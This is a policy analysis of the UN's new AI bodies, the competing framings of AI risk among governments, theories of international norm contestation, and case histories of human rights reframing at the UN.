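# Contested rule-making at the United Nations and the prospects of international AI safety bodies

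## The UN's AI bodies and the competing accounts of AI risk

The United Nations has two bodies that deal only with artificial intelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review research on AI and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual conference where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, set up both in August 2025 and gave neither any power over governments or companies. Any influence they gain will be over what governments think they ought to do about AI, and governments have very different ideas of what the danger is. Many governments have also long argued at the UN about what human rights require and who should run the internet.

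### How the UN makes a norm

A norm is a shared standard of what states ought to do, whether or not it is legally binding. One example is that people hold the same rights online as offline, which the General Assembly repeated in March 2024 in its first resolution on AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Assembly resolutions addressed to states are only recommendations, so a government that blocks websites can continue to do so. But campaigners and other governments can now cite the resolution when they criticize it. The Assembly has more power over the UN itself, where it can create a body, appoint its members and close it down.

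One or more states sponsor a draft resolution, and delegates negotiate its wording, mostly in private. Many drafts then go to one of the General Assembly's six main committees, on which every member state sits, before the full Assembly makes the final decision. AI has lately come up in the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters.

Most resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote, when the chair asks whether anyone objects and nobody does. Consensus can hide considerable disagreement. During the Second Committee's 2025 session, according to a United Nations transcript, Argentina's delegate dissociated the country from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy, in any of the resolutions, and promised to send a list.

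Any state can ask for a recorded vote instead, and the UN then publishes each state's choice. The published votes do not always match what states intended. In the record for the same session (UN General Assembly, 2025), Argentina and the United States voted against one draft and Israel abstained. Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour.

A single government can block consensus, but the General Assembly can still adopt the text by vote. Governments had planned to approve a declaration on pandemic preparedness by consensus in September 2026. The United States and a few others objected, so the text went back to the Assembly, which adopted it in October by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions, as allAfrica (2026) reported. The declaration would have been non-binding either way. Sponsors still prefer consensus because governments find it harder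 to disown a text they let through, and sponsors often drop or blur the contested parts to get it.

Delegates also save themselves trouble by reusing agreed language, meaning wording from earlier UN texts. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the two AI bodies grew, and again in the 2025 resolution that set them up. The resolution's paragraph on gaps in AI capacity follows the Compact almost word for word. If one delegation reopens a settled phrase, others will want to reopen the phrases they dislike, so most leave the old wording alone, which can give whoever got a phrase in first an advantage for years.

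The UN's 193 delegations negotiate through blocs. The largest is the G77 and China, with 134 developing countries, and others include the African Group and the European Union. In November 2024 Nigeria introduced a text on international tax cooperation for the African Group, and the Second Committee approved it by 125 votes to nine. The tax news service Regfollower lists Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom among the nine. Developing countries can win votes like this whenever they vote together, but they cannot make the outvoted countries act on the result. This matters for AI because the leading companies are in very few countries.

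### The Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI among other subjects. Governments adopted it without a vote in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future (Euronews, 2024). Its principles include affordable access to data and technology and a "human-centric" approach to AI. Governments also decided in the Compact to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue. The Compact has no enforcement mechanism, and a government that ignores it risks little more than criticism.

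The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the Panel's powers and limits. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They are to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if they see a need. UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* says the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

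The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) from the Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University. The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, including safe systems, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own name, so the summary does not represent agreement among governments. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether either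 body continues.

Neither body conducts inspections, and the Secretary-General has to staff both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions. The Assembly also confined them to the non-military domain. It deals with military uses in a separate track, and its 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* excludes civilian AI. The division is less clear in practice, since a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model.

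### What would count as an AI safety body

People use the phrase "international AI safety body" loosely. Here it means any international body that assesses the risks of AI, agrees rules, or checks compliance with them, or does more than one of these. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a mapping of 47 proposals for such bodies across seven functions, which range from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. The usual models are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

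The Panel only makes assessments, and the Dialogue is a place to discuss rules. The closest the Dialogue's mandate comes to agreeing rules is the "common understandings" due in 2027. Nobody at the UN checks compliance, although some governments run AI safety institutes that test models. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that when governments discussed the matter at the UN's 2024 summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

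### Five accounts of the danger

A framing is a way of describing a problem that determines what counts as the danger, who is responsible and what the remedy is. Five framings of AI risk recur at the UN. Speakers mix them freely, so they are better treated as arguments than as groups of speakers.

One account of AI risk concerns catastrophe, meaning very large harm through misuse or through loss of human control. In a September 2025 speech to the Security Council, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned against letting an algorithm decide the fate of humanity, UN News reported. Chesterman more specifically identifies the gap in global governance as the absence of red lines against AI that people could neither control nor contain. The case for an international body is that such harm would cross borders, so one careless developer could undo everyone else's caution. The difficulty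 is timing, since Chesterman points out that the League of Nations, the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency each came after a disaster, and on AI he sees "no consensus and even less willingness to act" together.

Human rights officials and campaigners focus on harm to identifiable people, such as someone refused a loan by a biased system or tracked by police using facial recognition. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in February 2026 that developers who build models without grasping basic social and ethical principles risk creating "Frankenstein's monster". In their view, most of the necessary law already exists, and states and companies are failing to apply it. This approach has the practical advantage of not requiring a new treaty first, but existing law has less to offer when nobody, including the developer, can stop a system.

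For many developing countries the greater danger is being left out. Khalilur Rahman, President of the General Assembly, closed the annual debate of world leaders in September 2026 by saying that AI governance must "prevent a new divide". Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports his count that 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. That was more than spoke about climate change or human rights. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the G7 countries were party to all of the seven most important AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries were party to none. The remedy is capacity-building in computing power, skills and institutions. Critics in the rights movement worry that more access, by itself, also means more surveillance.

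A fourth group of speakers warns that dependence on technology controlled by foreign governments and companies threatens state security and sovereignty. Russia sponsored a resolution on AI in the Second Committee in November 2026, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future "without the diktat of a number of countries and corporations" (translated from Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster). These speakers usually want governments alone to make the decisions, and want each government to be free to regulate at home. Small countries have good reasons to fear dependence on a handful of foreign suppliers, but the same argument also suits governments that want no outside scrutiny of how they use AI on their own populations.

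The Trump administration sees much of the danger in regulation itself. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said in June 2026, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg was presenting a declaration on AI opportunity and wanted partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework. On this account, rules prevent growth and discovery. The administration also objects to international control on the grounds that authoritarian governments might influence the bodies involved. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the US delegate, Lovelace, gave this reason for the US position and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

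### One model release, five readings

Suppose a company releases a model far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, a case similar to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Chesterman notes that cybersecurity worries after that release were beginning, by mid-2026, to change the calculation about red lines. How a delegate would want a UN body to respond depends on which danger the delegate has in mind.

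| Danger in view | What to measure | What to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Whether the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, help to make weapons or evade its operators' control | Common tests, disclosure above set thresholds, red lines |
| Harm to human rights | Who suffers from its use, including surveillance, discrimination and the conditions of the workers who label data | Human rights impact assessments, incident reports, audits, remedies for victims |
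| Unequal access | Which countries can afford it, run it and use it in their own languages | Money for computing power and training, open models |
| Security and sovereignty | Which states depend on it, and who could cut them off or spy through it | Decisions by governments only, and freedom to regulate at home |
| Regulation | Gains in output and research, and the delay and cost that rules impose | No global rules; voluntary partnerships |

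The top two rows follow proposals made to the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Impact assessments, incident reporting and auditing come from a joint submission by CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on digital rights (CCG and GNI, 2026). The other three rows are extrapolations, mostly from speeches, so they are less certain.

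The conflict would be sharpest if the company, fearing misuse, gave the model only to a short list of vetted customers, mostly in rich countries. A delegate worried about catastrophe would call that prudent. A delegate from a country left off the list, whose banks and hospitals run the same flawed software, would see the new divide happening, and Chumakov's complaint about corporations would sound more reasonable. Rights groups would ask who did the vetting and whether police forces were on the list. Helberg's government might well be content, as long as no international body had written the list.

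The Panel itself could do very little of this. Its members could not test the model, since their mandate is to synthesise existing research, and they could not demand the company's own results. They are also barred from prescribing policy, but that ban covers only the right-hand column of the table, not the middle one. By giving ten pages of an annual report to cyberattacks and one to languages, the Panel would in effect choose a framing without recommending anything. Governments that want to steer the Panel therefore have at least as much reason to care about which topics it covers and who sits on it as about its conclusions.

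### Who lines up with whom

Regime type is a rather poor predictor of the divisions over AI risk, although the quotations from Lovelace and Chumakov suggest a split between democracies and autocracies. It does matter, above all in disputes over surveillance and speech.

The United States led the March 2024 General Assembly resolution that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Its national security adviser said beforehand that adoption would be a "historic step forward". Two years later, under a different president, its officials were rejecting global governance of AI altogether. China, meanwhile, was "not opposed to international oversight" within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the two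 governments were planning their own talks about shared concerns. Sovereignty arguments do not come only from autocrats. Lovelace makes one in refusing to cede authority, and CCG and GNI want to preserve "digital sovereignty" for developing countries.

The vote on Russia's draft does not divide countries into clear camps either. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the Second Committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from both the United States and the European Union. The EU has passed the world's most extensive binding AI law, so it is unlikely to share Helberg's dislike of restriction. According to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), the draft was about supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Assembly had created without a vote fifteen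 months before. Some of the 57 presumably objected to the sponsor or the wording rather than to the two bodies. Russia argued largely in terms of access, saying that AI must not become the monopoly of a few states or companies, an argument that appeals to both democracies and autocracies in the developing world.

According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written submissions before the first Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first.

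Campaigners also disagree among themselves, and some of the strongest objections to the catastrophic-risk framing come from organisations with no sympathy for autocrats. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, published in 2024 by the digital rights group Access Now, makes a general case for basing AI rules on human rights. It first criticises loopholes in the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, then industry lobbying. In one paragraph, Access Now accuses groups aligned with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI disasters, of distracting the public from real harms. It also argues that fear of "science fiction risks that will never materialize" drains regulators' energy while surveillance and online abuse continue, and that such distractions suit companies that want to avoid strong rules.

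The claim about attention is serious here because the Dialogue has two days a year and the Panel writes one main report, so time spent on one danger leaves less for another. The claim about companies is weaker, since mandatory tests and disclosure thresholds would burden the largest developers most. "Never" looks rash after the cybersecurity alarm of 2026. CCG and GNI were more careful in their May 2026 submission. They asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity", but listed cybersecurity among their own priorities, alongside human rights and democracy.

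The positions had moved closer still by the time of the Geneva meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* summarises a gathering there of civil society groups and others, who pressed for recognition that human rights law applies throughout the life of an AI system. They also asked for agreed red lines and a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable, which is much of what Chesterman wants.

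## What theories of international norms predict

In the 1990s, scholars who thought norms mattered had trouble persuading their colleagues that norms played any part in international politics. After they won that argument, many of them described norms as more or less finished products that spread from the West to everyone else. Most of the theories below respond to that description. They predict that governments will keep disputing norms, and differ mainly on when a dispute does damage.

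### Disputes that strengthen a norm

Wiener's (2017) *A Theory of Contestation*, a summary of her 2014 book, treats open dispute about norms as normal. Her reasoning starts with people more than with states. Diplomats get their sense of what "privacy" or "fairness" requires from experience at home, so those from different countries read the same words differently even when all act in good faith.

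The vaguer a norm is, the more room governments have to dispute what it requires. Fundamental norms such as human rights have the widest moral reach and the least detail, so governments that all endorse them can still dispute each step that would put them into effect. A standard such as a fishing quota tells a boat's crew exactly what to do. Wiener calls the norms between these two types organising principles. One example is the idea in climate policy that all states share responsibility, but not equally.

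Whether disputes over a norm do any good depends on who can take part. Government negotiators can change the wording of a fisheries agreement, while a fisher can only keep to the quota or break it. Wiener expects more opposition from people with less access to negotiations. She concludes that institutions should give everyone affected a regular opportunity to object, because people who have argued over a norm are more likely to see it as their own.

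The Dialogue includes companies and campaigners, so it comes fairly close to Wiener's design, unlike the General Assembly. If she is right, rights groups should accept the Dialogue's conclusions more readily than anything the Assembly decides about AI without them.

Her theory is hard to test, partly because it is also an argument about how institutions ought to work, and partly because almost any quarrel fits it. Clifford Bob studied similar quarrels in campaigns over gay rights and gun control. In his view, as summarised by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (2017), the two sides hold irreconcilable values, the stronger side wins for a while, and the losers try to undermine the result.

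In *Things we lost in the fire*, a 2013 working paper, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that whether a dispute is useful or harmful depends on what people are disputing. Some disputes are about application, or whether a norm fits a particular situation and what it requires there. Others are about validity, or whether the norm itself is right.

The fight over generic AIDS drugs was mostly about the application of patent rules. Brazil and other countries wanted to make or import cheap copies of patented medicines. Most of them did not deny that patents should exist, but argued that a health emergency called for a wider exemption, and they got one. A government arguing this way has to take the norm for granted, and its argument helps settle what counts as breaking it. Zimmermann and colleagues say both effects renew people's sense that the norm binds them.

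Validity disputes differ because a government that rejects the norm itself no longer feels any need to explain its breaches. If other governments copy it, the norm weakens or is replaced. Several African states that had at first supported the International Criminal Court later questioned whether it should have authority over them at all. However, Zimmermann and colleagues add that a direct attack can help a norm if it provokes enough other states into defending it.

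*International Norm Disputes* (2023) tests the argument on six cases. Four are recent: the ban on torture, the duty to prosecute in the International Criminal Court, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The other two are privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to hold up when the dispute was about how to apply them and did not become permanent. In the recent cases, governments moved from disputing how a norm applied to disputing whether it was valid when they thought the institution's procedures were unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

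*Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) adds that the setting affects whether a challenge spreads. African objections to the duty to prosecute became more radical and spread to the wider system of international criminal justice, while American objections to the torture ban did not spread in the same way. The paper attributes this difference to hierarchy, which is much steeper around the International Criminal Court than among the UN committees that monitor human rights treaties.

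Both kinds of objection have already come up over AI. A government that says its facial-recognition cameras comply with human rights law is disputing how that law applies. Lovelace's statement that the United States will not cede authority over AI to international bodies is about validity, though she rejects international control of AI, not human rights. On this theory, it matters a good deal whether other governments start saying the same. Developing countries could also change their position. Many want the Panel, but if they decided that its membership or choice of topics favoured rich countries, they could go from complaining about particular findings to doubting whether the Panel should exist.

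Finished disputes are easier to sort this way than live ones. A government can say it accepts a norm and then interpret it so that it requires nothing. Zimmermann and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that disputes over application may change a norm so much that its supporters have to justify it again. It is also unclear how long a dispute must last before it counts as permanent.

### Defending things as they are

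The international relations scholar Alan Bloomfield called governments that resist new norms "norm antipreneurs", in contrast to the "norm entrepreneurs" who promote change. He argued that antipreneurs usually have the easier job, because existing rules and procedures tend to favour them, the other side has to make the case for change, and delaying a new norm is often as good as defeating it.

The status quo on AI is mostly an absence of global rules, which favours the United States and any other government that prefers to have none. On human rights, the established wording is largely liberal, so European governments defend it and China is among the countries pressing for change. Agreed language is hard to reopen in either case. Bloomfield's argument therefore suggests that proposals for new AI red lines will stall and that the old human rights phrases will survive.

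### Taking the dispute to another forum

A government that keeps losing in one organisation can take the subject to another. Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar, calls this regime shifting. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) quotes his explanation that it works by "broadening the policy spaces within which decisions are made" and describes how rich countries did it with patents.

In the late 1970s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries. They took the matter to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency responsible, where each state has one vote and developing countries were asking for lower standards for themselves. The United States and other rich countries then moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they could threaten sanctions and withhold tariff cuts. Developing countries had expected the talks to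 deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but they led to the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which set minimum standards for patents and other intellectual property that states can enforce through the World Trade Organization. WIPO struggled to stay relevant afterwards and regained some influence only when trade talks stalled.

This is an uncomfortable precedent for the Panel and the Dialogue, whose parent body also gives each state one vote.

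Morse and Keohane treat the patent story as one example of a general sequence. A coalition of states, sometimes with companies or campaigners, fails to change an organisation from inside. If the coalition has no alternative, the organisation carries on as before. If the coalition has one, the organisation normally adapts to keep it, unless the organisation doubts the threat to leave or someone with a veto blocks the change. If the organisation does not adapt, the coalition may move to another forum or create a new one, as donors did when they set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which challenged the World Health Organization's monopoly of authority.

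A challenge of this kind can also improve the original organisation. The UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it had listed as linked to Al-Qaida, without giving them a hearing. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi on the list, sued in the European courts, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that put the freeze into effect. The Council, which had made only minor changes before the ruling, then appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases and later made it harder to overrule her. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through her office, and only three requests had failed. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* gives a reason why this might happen more often. The paper argues that states must give something up to mount a challenge, so mounting one shows that they are serious, and the two institutions may then come to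 terms.

These ideas need some care when applied to AI. Morse and Keohane offer a concept for describing events and say they are not proposing an explanation. They also assume an established institution for others to challenge, whereas the Panel and the Dialogue are new. Since the main AI initiatives leave out so many countries, the two UN bodies could equally be called the challengers. But the United States has much better alternatives than the excluded countries do. It has most of the leading companies and could agree on rules with a handful of partners, which is roughly what Helberg proposed.

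### How authoritarian governments use international law

In *Authoritarian International Law?*, Ginsburg (2020) assumes that all leaders want to stay in office. A democratic leader needs a majority of voters, who can find out fairly easily what the government is doing. An authoritarian leader depends on a smaller group and has to control what everyone else learns. Losing office is also far worse for an authoritarian, who may face prison, exile or death, than for a democratic leader, whose party can win the next election.

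Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, predicts that authoritarian governments will avoid commitments whose downsides they can't foresee. He expects them to prefer negotiation to courts, because a public defeat before a judge could rally opponents at home. He also expects them to make shallower, more flexible agreements and to insist that states stay out of each other's internal affairs.

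His evidence partly fits the theory. Pairs of democracies concluded the vast majority of the roughly 9,000 bilateral treaties he examined from 1949 to 2017, though the count omits treaties that governments never deposited with the UN, and China deposited none until 1985. His comparison of 94 international organisations fits less well. Organisations with mostly authoritarian members mention human rights and democracy in their charters as often as democratic ones do, and are more likely to provide for settling disputes. Only the most authoritarian group mentions rights less and has fewer courts.

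Ginsburg reserves the term "authoritarian international law" for rules, practices and rhetoric that governments design to prolong authoritarian rule or extend its reach, not for every attempt to avoid outside interference. One method is to imitate existing practices. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, sends observers to its members' elections. These observers almost always declare the vote free and fair, even in Turkmenistan, which makes it harder for the public to know which observers to believe. An AI equivalent would be a process that is called an audit or impact assessment but never finds a problem. Ginsburg does not think that China or Russia wants to build a separate legal system. He expects them to add layers to existing institutions, so that each change looks small.

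In *Legal Games*, Hurd (2020) objects that Ginsburg's own account shows both democracies and autocracies using law to pursue their goals. Ginsburg concedes much of this, writing that powerful states dislike constraint whatever their system of government and that democracies have used international law for undemocratic ends. The objection is serious in the case of AI. An advisory panel without inspectors is the sort of body Ginsburg would expect authoritarian governments to prefer, but the United States did not want even that. The weakness of the UN's AI bodies is therefore poor evidence for his theory. Better evidence would be a consistent difference between democracies and autocracies, excluding the great powers, in their positions on open meetings or the independence of Panel members.

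### Repression, refutation, re-engineering, replacement

In "Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights" (*International Organization*, 2025), Rebecca Cordell and Alex Dukalskis go further than Ginsburg in describing methods, identifying four strategies that authoritarian states use against the human rights system.

Governments aim repression at the people who collect the evidence. They restrict campaign groups at home, especially those with foreign links, and pursue critics who have fled abroad. About 36 per cent of recorded cases of cross-border repression between 2010 and 2019 targeted activists.

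When evidence gets out despite their efforts to suppress it, governments turn to refutation. They call their critics tools of the West, point to abuses in the critics' own countries, or advertise progress on women's rights to distract from the rest of their record.

Re-engineering changes how an institution works. For example, some states block independent groups from registering with the UN and send government-controlled groups in their place. Alexander Cooley, who has studied China's and Russia's use of international organisations, describes the same practice.

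Replacement changes the idea itself, so that sovereignty, economic development or national security comes before individual liberty.

Cordell and Dukalskis regard repression and refutation as mainly defensive, and re-engineering and replacement as attempts to change the system for everyone. The four often occur together.

Cordell and Dukalskis also argue that the second Trump administration's retreat from human rights speeds up all of them. Cuts to foreign aid took money from groups that help dissidents withstand repression. The State Department dropped whole subjects, including peaceful assembly, from its 2025 human rights reports, which makes denial easier. The United States gave up influence it could have used against re-engineering when it left the UN Human Rights Council. Some American rhetoric now echoes the narratives that authoritarian governments want to put in place of liberal rights.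 Cordell and Dukalskis acknowledge that the United States has often violated the rights it promoted, but say that its money and pressure still increased the consequences for abuses elsewhere.

The cuts and withdrawals happened, and each of the four links is plausible. But the article came out in the same year as most of the cuts and withdrawals, which is too early to show how much difference they have made. *The End of Autocratic Norm Adaptation* gives a more hopeful forecast, that the liberal reforms many autocracies adopted after the Cold War will probably last as American support recedes.

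For the Panel, re-engineering looks like the most practical of the four strategies. Governments can lobby over who is appointed to it and which groups get to speak at the Dialogue. Repression is harder to observe, because a Panel member with family in a country that watches its citizens closely might write less about surveillance without anyone outside knowing. American opposition could also reduce funding, since both bodies depend partly on voluntary contributions.

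### Reframing as a correction

Cordell and Dukalskis treat the "right to development" as one of the ideas that autocracies prefer to individual rights. Many scholars would object that the established reading of human rights was already biased. Postcolonial writers argue that research on how "global" norms spread leaves out the role of colonial power in producing them and mistakes Western preferences for universal ones.

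Amitav Acharya, who worked on Southeast Asia, developed two ideas that give governments and movements outside the West a more active role. In localisation, local leaders adapt a foreign idea to fit local beliefs. In what he calls norm subsidiarity, they make their own rules, or reinterpret global ones, to protect themselves from "dominance, neglect, violation, or abuse" by stronger powers. States can also defend their sovereignty while accepting scrutiny. *Trading Sovereignty for Self-Determination* describes how states across the Global South gave their regional organisations more power to enforce rules, including human rights. They saw enforcement by former colonial powers as one-sided and argued that those powers should defer to the regional bodies.

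The generic drugs case is good evidence for this view. Developing countries changed how a global rule was interpreted, and patients benefited. But a government with something to hide can make the same argument. Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers credit a wide range of actors with resistance, including governments. A government that resists foreign pressure may be doing so on behalf of its citizens or at their expense.

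Sally Merry, an anthropologist who followed women's rights from treaty negotiations to local activists, thought that people could translate a norm into local terms as long as they kept its core, which for her included individual rights. A similar test would work for AI norms. Governments that read "human-centric" AI as entitling poor countries to computing power add a claim without weakening anyone's privacy. But citizens lose some protection if their government answers a complaint about surveillance by pointing to its new data centres.

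### Four things that can happen to a UN body

The classification used here is original, though parts of it clearly draw on these scholars' work. Its four outcomes are capture, dilution, displacement and resilience.

A body is captured when its procedures or findings come to serve one group of states or companies, contrary to its mandate. One sign would be a well-researched subject disappearing from the Panel's report after a government or company objected to it. Having members who share a government's views is not enough to show capture, since any panel of 40 people will include some.

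Dilution occurs when negotiators drop contested content from a text, or make it vague, so that the text can pass. Comparing successive drafts can reveal it. For example, an early draft might say that developers "shall disclose" test results, while the final one encourages them to consider doing so. The "common understandings" due in 2027 are more exposed to dilution than the co-chairs' annual summary, which doesn't need every government's agreement.

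Displacement happens when states move important decisions to another forum, leaving the first with little influence. The clearest sign would be if the governments of countries with leading AI companies agreed on testing or disclosure rules elsewhere, without drawing on the Panel's work. Attendance at the Dialogue is a weaker sign, because ministers may come to make speeches even if it doesn't affect decisions.

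A body is resilient if it keeps its mandate, independence and audience despite dispute. The best sign of resilience would be if the Panel published something an influential government disliked and the Assembly then renewed the Panel's mandate without narrowing it. If no one objects to the Panel's work, its survival will be weak evidence of resilience.

The outcomes can overlap. Negotiators may have to dilute a text to keep most governments involved, and if one side captures a body, the other may well leave.

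### Predictions for the Panel and the Dialogue

None of these scholars was writing about the UN's AI bodies, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. The last column gives the evidence that would count against each prediction.

| Theory | The Panel | The Dialogue | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener: access makes disputes productive | Most opposition comes from groups with no say in its membership or topics | Non-state groups with regular access accept its conclusions more readily | Groups that take part reject the conclusions as firmly as groups that don't |
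| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann: validity disputes do the damage | It survives quarrels over findings, but weakens if more governments deny that the UN should assess AI | Arguments over how human rights apply to AI strengthen the norm | Such denials spread and the Panel keeps its standing, or arguments over application empty the norm |
| Bloomfield: defenders have the advantage | Governments hold it to its narrow mandate | Red lines stall, and older human rights wording survives | Governments agree red lines over the objections of leading AI states |
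| Helfer, and Morse and Keohane: dissatisfied states go elsewhere | States with good alternatives ignore it, or win changes by threatening to | Displacement: the working rules come from other forums | Those states bring their rules to the UN despite having alternatives |
| Ginsburg: regime survival shapes cooperation | Autocracies resist independence and publicity more than democracies of similar power | Autocracies favour vague commitments and talks between governments, which leads to dilution | Positions follow a country's power or wealth, not its type of government |
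| Cordell and Dukalskis: four strategies, faster without the United States | Capture, through pressure on appointments and attacks on critical findings | Government-run groups crowd out independent ones | Independent groups and individual rights hold their place without American support |
| Acharya: reframing can correct a bias | Developing countries trust it more as it covers their own conditions | Access to AI becomes a priority alongside rights | Governments use access mainly to deflect criticism of surveillance |

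## Human rights at the UN: case histories of reframing

Governments argue over the meaning of human rights mainly in the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, which replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006. The General Assembly elects its 47 member states for three-year terms. Like the Assembly, the Council cannot make law, but it can appoint an independent expert, often called a special rapporteur, to report on one subject for years at a time. It can also send investigators to a country or ask its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 experts, for a study. States outside the Council may propose texts and amendments but have no vote.

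A government that wants to change what human rights mean can therefore try to get a new phrase into a resolution, or try to change what UN experts and officials do. Scholars of authoritarian influence treat these as separate strategies, replacement and re-engineering. In the four cases below, one often happened without the other.

Case histories can trace who proposed a phrase, which governments changed sides and what a commissioned study led to, but they are poor evidence of how typical such fights are. The Council adopted 25 of its 28 texts by consensus in summer 2026, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). These four cases are also well known because they came to a vote, so they exclude any reframing that passed unnoticed or that a sponsor gave up in private. Statistical studies, which include every recorded vote, are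 a better guide to frequency.

| Text | Where and when | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation of religions | Assembly, December 2005 | 101 | 53 | 20 |
| Defamation of religions | Assembly, December 2007 | 108 | 51 | 25 |
| Defamation of religions | Council, March 2009 | 23 | 11 | 13 |
| Defamation of religions | Council, March 2010 | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| Defamation of religions | Assembly, December 2010 | 79 | 67 | 40 |
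| Traditional values | Council, October 2009 | 26 | 15 | 6 |
| Traditional values | Council, March 2011 | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Traditional values | Council, September 2012 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| Mutually beneficial cooperation | Council, March 2018 | 28 | 1 | 17 |
| Mutually beneficial cooperation | Council, June 2020 | 23 | 16 | 8 |
| Mutually beneficial cooperation | Council, March 2021 | 26 | 15 | 6 |
| Proposal to debate Xinjiang | Council, October 2022 | 17 | 19 | 11 |
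| Expert on sexual orientation, created | Council, June 2016 | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| Expert on sexual orientation, renewed | Council, July 2019 | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| Expert on sexual orientation, renewed | Council, July 2022 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Expert on sexual orientation, renewed | Council, July 2025 | 29 | 15 | 3 |

### "Defamation of religions", 1999 to 2011

In 1999 Pakistan asked the Commission on Human Rights to condemn the defamation of Islam. It was acting for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a bloc of mostly Muslim countries now called the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Some members objected to singling out one faith, so the Commission changed the wording to "defamation of religions" and adopted the text without a vote. The OIC proposed a new version every year. From 2005 it also proposed the text in the General Assembly, according to USCIRF (2010), a US government commission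 on religious freedom.

The sponsors presented the resolutions as a response to racism. In 2005 Yemen, speaking for the OIC, said the draft implemented the outcome of the UN's 2001 conference against racism in Durban, and Egypt said the draft was only about respect for religion. Both statements are recorded by Human Rights Voices, an advocacy site hostile to the resolution. The site gives the vote as 88 to 52, but the UN General Assembly's *Combating defamation of religions* (2005) has a roll call of 101 to 53. The lower count is probably from the committee vote.

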